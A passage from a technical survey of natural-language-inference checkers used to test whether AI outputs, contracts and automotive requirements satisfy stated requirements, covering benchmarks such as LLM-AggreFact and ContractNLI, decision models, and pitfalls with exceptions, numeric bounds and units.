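| "Please bring your receipt." | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| "Sorry, that was our old policy, and we now give refunds for 60 days." | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The reply passes because the highest entailment score is 0.97, even though the customer will think she has 60 days. The rule doesn't use the 0.94 in the last column.

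A simple fix is to take the highest contradiction score as well, and to pass the reply only if that score is low and the highest entailment score is high. This needs no extra computation, because the NLI model already produces both kinds of score. When Laban and colleagues gave SummaC-Conv the contradiction scores as well as the entailment scores, its balanced accuracy changed by at most one point with any of three NLI models. But their premises were news articles, in which writers seldom retract what they have just said, so the experiment is weak evidence about chatbots that correct themselves.

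Splitting the reply into sentences can also cause false alarms. If the reply ends, "Furniture is different. You have 60 days to get your money back," the last sentence seems to contradict the 30-day limit when it is read without the one before it. When both scores are high, it makes sense to have a person or a stronger model read the whole reply. The problem is worse in contracts, where an exception may be several clauses away from the rule it limits.

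### When a fact needs two sentences

Splitting can also break up the required content. Suppose a chatbot replies, "There's a time limit on refunds. It's 30 days after purchase." The first sentence doesn't include the number of days, and "it" in the second is unclear without the first. An NLI model might reasonably label each sentence neutral towards "Refunds end after 30 days," so the reply fails even though a customer would understand it.

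Laban and colleagues expected this kind of trouble with summaries that merge several article sentences into one. They tried splitting the article into pairs of sentences, which raised SummaC-Conv's score by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. But their pairs didn't overlap (1 and 2, 3 and 4), so a fact spread over sentences 2 and 3 was still split. A tester can use overlapping pairs instead (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4), which need no more tests than single sentences do.

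Sometimes splitting has the opposite effect and creates false support. If a reply says, "Here's a common myth about our shop. Refunds end after 30 days," the second sentence alone entails the requirement. The tester can catch this error only by including the previous sentence.

### Larger chunks, chosen premises and better training

Later methods mostly give the model more context or train it to use context better:

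- AlignScore, from 2023, cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens instead of sentences. It still splits the summary into sentences, takes the highest score over the chunks and averages over the summary. Its model learned from several related tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, as well as from NLI.
- INFUSE, from 2024, builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. It ranks the document's sentences by how relevant they are, adds them to the premise one at a time and stops when more sentences no longer help. It also breaks complex summary sentences into simpler ones.
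- StructScore, from 2025, is for long documents. It divides them according to their discourse structure, meaning how sentences explain, contrast with or elaborate on each other, and uses the same information to weight the sentence scores.
- MiniCheck, from 2024, changes the training data. A language model writes documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together. Removing one of the two produces a similar document that no longer supports the fact. A small model that learns from such examples has to combine sentences to get the right label.

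All four can help with the reply that splits the limit over two sentences. The self-correcting reply is harder. AlignScore will process both limits together if they fall in the same chunk. In a long reply they may fall in different chunks, and taking the maximum over chunks then hides the contradiction, just as taking the maximum over sentences did. INFUSE could also miss the contradiction if it stops adding sentences once it has added the one with the 30-day limit.

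### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

MiniCheck also introduced LLM-AggreFact, now a standard public test for this kind of checker. Each item has a source text, a claim and a human label for whether the source supports the claim. The 11 datasets cover news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia citations and answers to questions, among other texts. The leaderboard reports balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the 11 results.

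LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, from the time of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported that the best checker was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which beat much larger general models. Cost was a major reason to want small checkers, since running the whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

Hobbs and Hinson copied the following scores from the leaderboard and rechecked them on 15 November 2026. The last row shows their own system, GauntletScore. Both news datasets use full articles, but CNN summaries have several sentences and XSum summaries have one.

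| System | Average of 11 datasets | CNN summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they tested it themselves. They froze the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score, but outsiders can't rerun the system. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average score is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the ranking of the top few systems means little.

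The difference between 74.4 and 79.5 also doesn't measure five years of progress, because the scores come from different datasets and, unlike SummaC, systems on this leaderboard don't get a separate threshold for each dataset.

### Decision models

The six published systems in the table are all decision models, a type of checker that became popular in autumn 2026. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In September, Almeida (2026) announced one of these models for his company, TypeSafe, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. Two weeks later, Ollama (2026), whose software runs models on a user's own computer, added support for three more, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

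At least some decision models are modified language models. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, an earlier relative of the two Nimble models in the table, is an adapter for Qwen3.5-9B, according to its model card. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what an existing model does. Almeida says Jev has a new architecture and that its training rewards accurate probabilities. He says it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens.

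He also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate," which is true only in the sense that it can't make up sentences. It can still choose the wrong answer, and its balanced accuracy on the leaderboard implies that it does so about a fifth of the time, with good and bad claims weighted equally.

For requirement checks, a decision model works much like an NLI model whose labels the tester can choose. The tester could ask, "What refund limit does the reply give?" and offer four answers: 30 days, a different limit, no stated limit, or conflicting limits. The third answer serves as the neutral label that some NLI models lack, and the fourth covers replies in which the chatbot corrects itself. LLM-AggreFact only tests whether a source supports a claim, so a tester would need labelled replies to measure how well a model uses the other options.

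The probabilities can help decide which cases need a second check. GauntletScore runs two decision models on each claim, and Hobbs and Hinson report that when both gave a high probability that the source supported the claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. But this settled only 20% of the claims, and 78% of all claims in the benchmark are supported anyway.

### Why multi-sentence summaries score so low

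All six decision models score below 68% on the CNN summaries. Only ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, is harder for them, at around 60%. The score is the average of the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, which makes the CNN result look better than it is. One of GauntletScore's two decision models, used alone, scored 67.1% on these summaries even though it caught only 21 of the 57 bad ones, because it passed 97.4% of the good ones.

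Hobbs and Hinson say that a typical bad CNN summary is mostly right but has one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts, asks several models about them, and accepts the claim only if every part holds. It caught 33 of the 57. It was also right about 15 summaries that the decision model got wrong, and eight of these cases depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. AI agents classified the cases, and no person checked them. The eight cases fit the 2021 result that the better NLI model did best when the article was kept whole and the summary was split into sentences.

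A general-purpose model can also catch such errors without splitting the text. GauntletScore's third model, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 75.0% on a sample of the CNN claims when Hobbs and Hinson gave it each article and summary whole. GauntletScore scored 77.1% on the same sample, but with so few bad summaries, a gap of two points could easily be chance. A strong general model may therefore not need the splitting, but it is slower and costs more per claim.

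The pattern is similar but weaker when the results are grouped by the length of the source text. The middle columns show results for GauntletScore's two decision models, each used alone to judge the whole claim.

| Source length | Decision model A | Decision model B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 80.2% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| 200 to 399 words | 78.5% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| 400 to 799 words | 74.2% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
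| 800 words or more | 74.7% | 74.3% | 77.4% |

The decision models score about six points lower on the longest sources than on the shortest. Length may not be the only cause, because each row contains a different mix of datasets. The drop is much smaller than the failure Laban's team saw on long documents in 2021, but 800 words is only about two pages, and the table doesn't report even longer sources separately.

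Checking claims part by part also makes a checker stricter. Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore caught 77% of unsupported claims, while decision model A caught 67%. But GauntletScore passed only 82% of supported claims, while the decision model passed 89%. This second gap was widest on claims from Wikipedia, where GauntletScore passed 71% of supported claims and the decision model passed 88%. According to Hobbs and Hinson, many of the Wikipedia claims that GauntletScore wrongly rejected were fair paraphrases or included a trivial detail that the source didn't confirm.

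This strictness matters most when bad outputs are rare. In the largest dataset, RAGTruth, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there is 87.8%, but its published rates imply that it flagged about 1,150 unsupported claims and 2,280 supported ones, so two out of three flags were wrong. Decision model A alone would have raised about 2,100 flags, nearly half of them right, but missed about 150 more unsupported claims than GauntletScore.

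## Contracts: fixed hypotheses tested against whole agreements

Lawyers reviewing contracts of the same type check each one for the same points, such as whether the other side may keep copies of confidential documents. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) turns this routine into an entailment test. It tests 17 hypotheses about non-disclosure agreements, in which a party promises to keep another's information secret, against each of 607 agreements. For each pair, a system must choose entailment, contradiction or "not mentioned" (neutral). For the first two labels, it must also identify the passages that support its choice.

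ContractNLI is the closest large dataset to a requirements checklist. It tests the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination of Agreement," against every agreement. The agreement is the premise, as an AI system's output would be in a requirements check. Koreeda and Manning left out hypotheses about whether a clause exists at all, so all 17 concern what the agreement provides.

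### How people labelled the agreements

The agreements came from web searches and from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public archive. Koreeda and Manning wrote the hypotheses after comparing agreements, had paralegals review them, and gave annotators a guideline with examples for each hypothesis. They also split every agreement into passages, each a sentence or a list item, with an average of about 78 per agreement.

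For most agreements, two crowdworkers separately marked the passages that were relevant to each hypothesis, and were told to miss as little as possible. A researcher then merged their passages and decided the label. The evidence had to be short but make sense by itself. For example, if a list item reads only "(ii) to its auditors", the evidence also needs the opening words that state who may disclose what.

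The researcher looked only at the passages the workers had marked in the training agreements, but read most of the test agreements in full. A "not mentioned" label in the training data may therefore mean only that two people found nothing, while the same label in the test data is usually based on a reading of the whole agreement.

### Overlapping windows

Koreeda and Manning built their system, Span NLI BERT, on a language model that can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and 86% of the agreements are longer than that. The system therefore processes each agreement in windows. Each new window starts 64 or 128 tokens before the first passage that has not yet appeared whole, so every passage appears complete in at least one window, with some of the text before it. Windows of fixed spacing would cut some passages in half and leave others without context.

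The model reads each window together with the hypothesis. It gives every passage a probability of being evidence, and the window a probability for each of the three labels. It is trained on both tasks at once. Many windows contain no evidence even when the whole agreement entails the hypothesis, so training ignores the label for windows without evidence.

To get one label for the agreement, the system takes a weighted average of the windows:

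P(label) = Σ wₘ pₘ(label) / Σ wₘ

Here pₘ(label) is the label's probability in window m, and the weight wₘ is the average evidence probability of the passages in that window. Suppose an agreement fills five windows. One contains a clause that permits copying and has a weight of 0.30 and an entailment probability of 0.90. The other four each have a weight of 0.01 and an entailment probability of 0.05. The weighted average is 0.80, but a plain average would be 0.22. In practice, the larger models averaged 80% accuracy with the weights and 45% without them.

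Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, which is a weakness when the agreement doesn't mention the point. All the weights are then tiny, but one window with a vaguely relevant passage can still outweigh the rest.

### Results in 2021

The table gives accuracy and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Koreeda and Manning computed F1 for each hypothesis and averaged the results.

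| System | Accuracy | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 67.4% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Span NLI BERT | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Same design, larger model with extra contract training | 89.2% | 0.86 | 0.41 |

The model scored far lower on contradiction than on the other labels. Only 220 of the 2,091 test pairs are contradictions, and only around half of the hypotheses have both entailments and contradictions. Some of the scores averaged into the 0.36 must therefore rest on very few contradictions, which makes it a harsh summary of the model's ability.

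Part of the weakness came from the search for evidence. When Koreeda and Manning gave the model the correct passages and asked it only to choose between entailment and contradiction, F1 for contradiction rose from 0.49 to 0.62, while F1 for entailment hardly changed. The system still did well at finding evidence. With the threshold set so that it found 80% of the marked passages, 79% of the passages it picked were right.

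### A ban and its exception

Contracts often state a general rule and then take something out of it, which Koreeda and Manning call negation by exception. Suppose an agreement contains these two clauses, several pages apart:

- Clause 3: "The Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party."
- Clause 9: "Clause 3 does not apply to the Recipient's auditors."

One of the 17 hypotheses is that the receiving party may share some confidential information with some third parties.

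| Text the model reads | Label |
|---|---|
| Clause 3 alone | Contradiction |
| Clause 9 alone | Not mentioned |
| Both clauses | Entailment |

Clauses 3 and 9 must be read together to see that the recipient may show the information to its auditors. Clause 3 alone seems to rule out all sharing, and clause 9 doesn't state what clause 3 is about. The model therefore needs both clauses in one premise, as with the refund limit spread over two sentences.

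An exception also differs from an ordinary "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) describes an exception as subtracting one set from another. Clause 9 removes only auditors from the set of forbidden recipients, so the agreement still contradicts "The Recipient may share Confidential Information with its suppliers." A checker that treats clause 9 as cancelling clause 3 would get this second hypothesis wrong.

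Koreeda and Manning measured the effect on 61 development agreements, leaving out the "not mentioned" pairs. They reported accuracy separately for pairs with a hypothesis's more common label and pairs with its rarer one.

| Where the exception is | Common label | Rarer label |
|---|---|---|
| In the same passage | 92% | 40% |
| No exception in the same passage | 91% | 77% |
| In another passage | 90% | 0% |
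| No exception in another passage | 98% | 72% |

The model seems to have defaulted to each hypothesis's usual answer when an exception made the text hard to follow. The 0% is based on a handful of pairs, since only 6% of the pairs in that row had the rarer label.

Recent models handle single exceptions much better but have had trouble with exceptions to exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It wrongly rejected the other seven, and did so again in all 70 repeat attempts. Prompting it to consider each exemption separately cut the wrong rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April, the model's error rate on the original test had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although its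 name and version had not changed. Simpson and his co-authors sell a rival product based on a logic solver, but the sudden improvement is a problem for any tester, because a checker that relies on a hosted model can change between audits.

### What it takes to say "not mentioned"

A reviewer can check an entailment label by reading the quoted passage and perhaps looking for exceptions. A "not mentioned" label comes with no passage. To check it, the reviewer has to reread the whole agreement, because any of the 78 passages could prove it wrong. For the same reason, a checker that retrieves the five most relevant passages and finds nothing has shown only that those five neither support nor contradict the hypothesis.

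The rule for combining scores can add errors. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), an NLI model scored retrieved sentences one at a time to verify scientific claims, and the final step compared only the entailment and contradiction scores. Of the 1,025 claims without enough evidence either way, the system labelled 978 as supported or contradicted. In one case it answered "support" even though neutral had 97% of the probability.

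Having a model read a whole agreement has become cheap. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the full text of the 123 test agreements and asked for all 17 labels at once. Each agreement cost from 0.02 cents with the decision model Jev to 9 cents with GPT-6 Astra.

A full reading doesn't guarantee the right label, though. In a follow-up, they took one hypothesis for each of 93 agreements and asked for its label 12 times. Jev recognised 92% of the contradictions but only 60% of the "not mentioned" cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 66% and 85%. Only 13 of the pairs were contradictions, so the 92% and 66% are rough. Jev gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on 17 pairs. The correct label for 13 of these was "not mentioned", but Jev labelled eight of them as contradictions and five as entailments. In a requirement check, the five false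 entailments would be the dangerous errors, because a draft that lacks a required clause would pass.

### Labels in 2026

General language models not trained on these agreements still label them less accurately than the 2021 system. The ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 74% and 83%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten open models that government inspectors could run on their own computers, since the documents inspectors review are often confidential. They also retrained Span NLI BERT, which scored 86.9%, close to the original result. The best open model, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, reached 81.2%, but its average F1 on contradiction was 0.44, higher than that of every 2021 system.

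Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,477 labels from the training agreements, which took under three hours on one graphics card. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 90%, level with the best 2021 result. The largest gain was on "not mentioned" cases, where the share correctly identified rose from 59% to 90%. For contradictions, counted over all pairs together, it rose from 76% to 83%. The agreements and their labels have been public since 2021, so the model's earlier training data may have included some of the answers.

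Models trained on ContractNLI probably learn some of its annotators' conventions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 ContractNLI examples by strict logic, and 71 moved from entailment to neutral. In one example, a clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis says that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer may treat these as the same, but strictly the first doesn't imply the second unless the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the strict labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral. A model that scores 80% without training on ContractNLI may therefore be losing some marks on pairs where careful people would disagree.

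Real documents may also be messier than the test. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite examples to make them harder while keeping the correct answer, and the accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models on ContractNLI fell by 15.6% on average. They checked that each answer stayed the same, but compared this check with human judgement only on two other datasets, not on contracts, so some of the rewritten examples may have the wrong label.

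High scores on short excerpts are weak evidence of how well a model handles whole agreements. *CEBench* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported F1 scores of up to 0.96 for models of that time, but it gave the models the marked evidence with a little surrounding text. The models therefore didn't have to search the agreement for evidence, which is most of what makes "not mentioned" difficult to judge.

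### Evidence in 2026

Nayakanti and colleagues also asked each model to quote its evidence word for word, and compared the quotations with the passages that people had marked. In the table, "exact quotations" is the share of answers that contained quotations, all of them verbatim from the agreement. The evidence score for Span NLI BERT follows from its 79% precision at 80% recall.

| System | Training on these agreements | Label accuracy | Evidence F1 | Exact quotations |
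|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span NLI BERT (2021) | Labels and passages | 87.5% | 0.80 | Not applicable |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 74.7% | 0.49 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 77.1% | 0.59 | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 78.6% | 0.63 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 80.8% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Labels only | 89.6% | 0.56 | 73% |

The newer models are well behind the 2021 system, Span NLI BERT, at finding evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because Span NLI BERT chose from a ready-made list of passages and was trained on half a million human decisions about which passages counted as evidence.

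The low scores come mostly from quoting too little. The trained Qwen model's quotations matched a marked passage 88% of the time, but it found only 42% of the marked passages. It usually gave one quotation, while people had marked two passages per pair on average, including ones that repeated the same point. A single good quotation may be enough to justify "the recipient may keep copies," but a reviewer checking the ban in clause 3 will reach the wrong conclusion if they see only one of the two clauses.

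Evidence scores were slightly lower for contradictions (0.53) than for entailments (0.57). Accurate labels also didn't reliably come with good evidence. GPT-5.2 had the most accurate labels of the untrained models, but it tied for the lowest evidence score and had the fewest exact quotations. A tester who wants verdicts that people can check has to measure label accuracy and evidence quality separately.

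### Using the method on AI drafts

A company that has an AI system draft its non-disclosure agreements can write one checklist of hypotheses, each with the label it wants, and run it on every draft. For the hypothesis "may share with some third parties", a company that receives secrets may want entailment, while one that discloses them may want contradiction. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has a task of this kind, in which one of four policy profiles, such as "risk-averse", determines which rules apply to a contract. The checker can also list clauses that are too ambiguous to decide. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checked five real agreements against 95 guidelines from a company's internal playbook and reported the supporting passage with each finding.

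Asking for evidence also works well when checking AI drafts, because a simple text search can confirm that a quotation is in the draft, and the reviewer can start reading there. Companies that have kept only their past verdicts can still benefit, since training on labels alone raised Qwen's evidence score from 0.49 to 0.56. AI drafts need the same attention to exceptions as human ones. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a test of clauses written by four language models, grades definitions, exceptions and cross-references, among other things.

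Koreeda and Manning wrote the 17 hypotheses for one kind of contract, so they don't apply to other kinds, and the accuracy figures may not either. Nayakanti and colleagues found that a program could get 66% of the labels right by giving each hypothesis a fixed answer without reading any agreement. In 2021, Koreeda and Manning replaced the text of each hypothesis with a meaningless symbol and retrained their model, and its accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. The model had mostly learned 17 separate questions from examples, and would have had no basis for answering an eighteenth. A company that adds a requirement to its checklist therefore has to label examples for it or use an untrained language model, which got about one label in five wrong on these agreements.

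## Automotive requirements: numbers, units and specialist terms

Requirements for car parts are short, technical sentences, and many set a number with a unit, such as the lowest oil temperature at which a part must work. A large manufacturer may have hundreds of thousands of requirements, so some are likely to contradict each other. Volkenandt and Rumpe tested whether language models can find these contradictions in *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* (2026). Companies rarely publish or label their requirements, so no automotive counterpart to ContractNLI existed. Volkenandt and Rumpe built their own test set from 2,497 real German requirements in nine documents, each about a different vehicle component.

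### From 2,497 requirements to 21,627 pairs

GPT-4o wrote two contradictory versions of each requirement. It then paraphrased the original and both contradictions, using one to three randomly chosen rewriting steps. A step could change the sentence structure, replace words, or make the text longer or shorter. After some cleaning, 2,403 sets of six sentences remained. Volkenandt and Rumpe paired the sentences as follows:

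- **Entailment:** each sentence with its own paraphrase, which gives three pairs per set.
- **Contradiction:** the original or its paraphrase with one of the four contradictory sentences. This gives eight possible pairs per set, from which they sampled three.
- **Neutral:** unrelated requirements from anywhere in the collection.

Each class has 7,209 pairs. The researchers used 20,000 of the 21,627 pairs for testing and the rest for improving prompts.

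After inspecting the data by hand, the researchers estimated that 0.72% of the entailment labels, 1.43% of the contradiction labels and none of the neutral labels were wrong, or about 0.7% overall. The best model disagreed with only 2.6% of the labels, so wrong labels could account for more than a quarter of its apparent mistakes. The requirements are confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

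The construction also makes the task easier than real work. Two randomly chosen requirements are usually about different things, so the neutral pairs are easy to recognise. The entailment pairs are all paraphrases, so none tests whether a strict requirement entails a looser one.

GPT-4o was also tested on contradictions it had written, which may have helped it. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) reports that contradictions written by GPT-4 have a recognisable style. A single feature, measured on one text without comparing it to another, separated contradictions from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.99 on two benchmarks. The automotive set partly guards against this, because two-thirds of its entailment pairs also consist of invented contradictions. But a model could still score higher by detecting that one text in a pair comes from a real requirement and the other from an invented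 one.

### Results

The two NLI models in the table were trained on general text in many languages. None of the models was trained on automotive requirements.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, contradiction | F1, entailment | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (NLI model) | 81.0% | 0.739 | 0.874 | 0.808 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (NLI model) | 84.0% | 0.792 | 0.907 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.1% | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
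| GPT-4o mini, optimised prompt | 96.9% | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 96.2% | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.958 |

Contradiction had the lowest F1 score in every setup, including four that the table leaves out. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.2 points and raised GPT-4o mini's by 0.3. An automatic prompt optimiser helped GPT-4o mini more than step-by-step reasoning did, but it could add solved examples to the prompt, so the model may have partly learned how this dataset assigns labels. Both GPT models date from 2024. Newer models may well do better, but because of the label errors, this dataset can show little further improvement.

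All the models did worse on heavily reworded pairs, in which the two texts had gone through at least three rewriting steps in total. Error rates were 39.5% to 75.0% higher on these than on the other pairs. These are relative increases, so GPT-4o's error rate would rise from a little over 2% to between 3.2% and 3.6%, and mDeBERTa's from about 16% to about 25%. Some of the extra errors may be wrong labels, because each rewriting step is another chance to change a requirement's meaning by accident.

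### Comparing requirements is not the same as checking an output

Both texts in every pair are requirements, so the 97.4% measures how well GPT-4o compares two requirements, not how well it would judge whether an output meets one. To check an AI-drafted data sheet, the tester would use it as the premise and a satisfaction statement such as "The pump works at -35 °C" as the hypothesis.

Volkenandt and Rumpe treat both contradiction and entailment between requirements as reasons for an engineer to look at the pair, and neutral as harmless. But when a data sheet must state something, entailment is a pass and neutral is an omission. The study's neutral pairs are a poor test of omissions, because a data sheet that leaves out only the pump's lowest temperature is still about the right pump and may give its weight, voltage and highest temperature.

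The study is more relevant to an AI system that rewords or translates requirements, since the new version has to mean the same as the old one. However, it tests only single sentences.

Sood and Sprenger (2024) came closer to an output check in *AutoComply*, a master's thesis with Volvo. They asked language models whether a test script covered a requirement, for example that the system must use the last valid value if a signal goes missing. The open models of the time, which were much weaker than current ones, weren't good enough, and neither solved examples nor extra background knowledge helped. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers added unrelated code, even to very simple scripts.

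### A minimum of -35 °C: exact value or bound?

Volkenandt and Rumpe illustrate their method with an invented requirement for a part designed for a minimum oil temperature of -35 °C. The contradictory version changes the figure to -25 °C. A part that works at -35 °C may well work at -25 °C too, and would then meet both requirements.

The label depends on whether the temperatures are read as exact values or as bounds. Let T be the lowest oil temperature at which the part works. If they are exact values, the requirements are T = -35 and T = -25, which contradict each other. If they are bounds, the requirements are T ≤ -35 and T ≤ -25, and the first entails the second.

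| Premise | Hypothesis | Label if exact | Label if a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of -35 °C | Minimum of -25 °C | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Minimum of -25 °C | Minimum of -35 °C | Contradiction | Neutral |

The exact reading makes sense for checking a specification. If two lines give different values for the same parameter, an engineer should find out why, even if one part could satisfy both. But it works badly for checking a product or its data sheet, because a pump that works down to -40 °C would fail for being better than required.

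One of the paraphrases in the same example says the part must withstand "at least -35 °C". An engineer would probably take this to mean -35 °C or colder. But -25 is greater than -35, so read literally, the requirement would pass a part that withstands only -25 °C. The paraphrase was supposed to preserve the meaning, but it introduced an ambiguity.

The tester can avoid the problem by writing the range into the hypothesis, as in "The pump works at every oil temperature from -35 °C upwards." If only one value is acceptable, the tester should specify that too, as in "The bolt is exactly 8 mm wide." Refund rules need the same precision, because a reply offering 60 days breaks a shop's own 30-day limit but satisfies a law that gives customers at least 30 days.

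### How well models handle bounds and units

Models can wrongly reject figures that lie within a stated range and wrongly accept figures that miss a limit. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took claims that fact-checkers had rated as true and replaced exact figures with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent", so the claims were still true. GPT-4o accepted 80% of the original claims but only 55% of the versions with ranges. GPT-5's acceptance rate fell only from 76% to 73%, so this mistake seems to have become less common.

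Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, found the opposite mistake in a small model, Qwen3-8B, that they had trained to detect changed numbers in claims. It identified 97.7% of the claims made false by a change, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. They then tested it on 5,227 pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed only in a number, with one passage supporting a claim and the other refuting it. The trained model judged both passages correctly in 54% of the pairs, down from 84% before training. In one case, it labelled "$24.9 million" as supporting a claim of more than $25 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which isn't enough when a claim sets a limit.

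A prompt that explained this mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on such passages as well as on changed claims brought the score to 97%. A good result on one type of number test therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For a limit of -35 °C, the tester should try outputs with values on both sides, such as -34 °C and -36 °C.

GPT-5.4 Pro's 74.0% is low mainly because of two unusual changes, hiding the digits behind "#" symbols and making percentages negative. It recognised 86% to 93% of the false claims for each of the other four types of change, but only 17% of those with hidden digits. In the 2025 experiments, models often filled in such gaps from the evidence instead of checking the claim. Neutral would be a better label than false for a claim with a missing number, but neither label is a pass. An AI-written data sheet with a placeholder where the temperature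 should be might pass a check because the model fills in the gap in the same way.

Units are another source of error. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger (*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*). The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were close.

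The models seemed to rely on two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, rather than converting both quantities to the same unit. These cues conflict when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. For close metric lengths, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in one small model's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The 2% figure is low partly because all the differences were small. However, limits are often tested with close values, where these models were weakest.

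The effect of changing units varies a lot between models. Atta-Duncan (2026, *Same Quantity, Different Answer*) gave five models word problems, then the same problems with quantities in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9% correct, and most of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.6 points, and three versions of Qwen3.5 lost nothing. These were calculation problems, not entailment tests, but an entailment checker also has to convert units when the requirement is in bars and the data sheet is in kilopascals.

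An ordinary program can convert units and compare numbers without error, so the language model only has to find the number, its unit, what it measures, and whether it is a minimum, a maximum or an exact value. A mistake in any of these will still produce a wrong verdict, but a person can check four short entries more easily than a single label.

### What the dataset leaves out

Volkenandt and Rumpe deliberately left out conflicts that a reader can't find by comparing two sentences using common sense. These excluded conflicts fall into three main kinds and probably include many of the ones engineers most need help with.

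Some requirements depend on terms defined elsewhere in the document. Suppose one requirement says that the pump must start within two seconds in normal operation, and another allows ten seconds at -30 °C. They seem to conflict, but they don't if the document defines "normal operation" as an oil temperature above -20 °C. Headings can matter too, since "The maximum current is 2 A" means different things in the chapters on the fuel pump and the heater.

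*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem in documents that set out how AI models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A checker given only the rules reports conflicts that examples or exceptions elsewhere in the document already resolve. The proposed system therefore gives a language model each rule with its context. The system reports a conflict only if the model can describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply and the context doesn't resolve the conflict. A tester can do something similar by adding the relevant definitions to the premise.

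Finding out which requirements need a definition is harder. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) tested four models on requirements that people without background knowledge may misread. The best model, GPT-4o mini, had an average recall of 0.75 on two documents.

The second kind is a conflict between three or more requirements that are compatible in pairs. Fazelnia, Koscinski and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Use of Natural Language Inference*, give an example about locked accounts:

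1. When an account is locked, the system emails the owner.
2. When an account is locked, the system also sends the owner a text message.
3. An owner who has already had a notification by email doesn't get the same one by text message.

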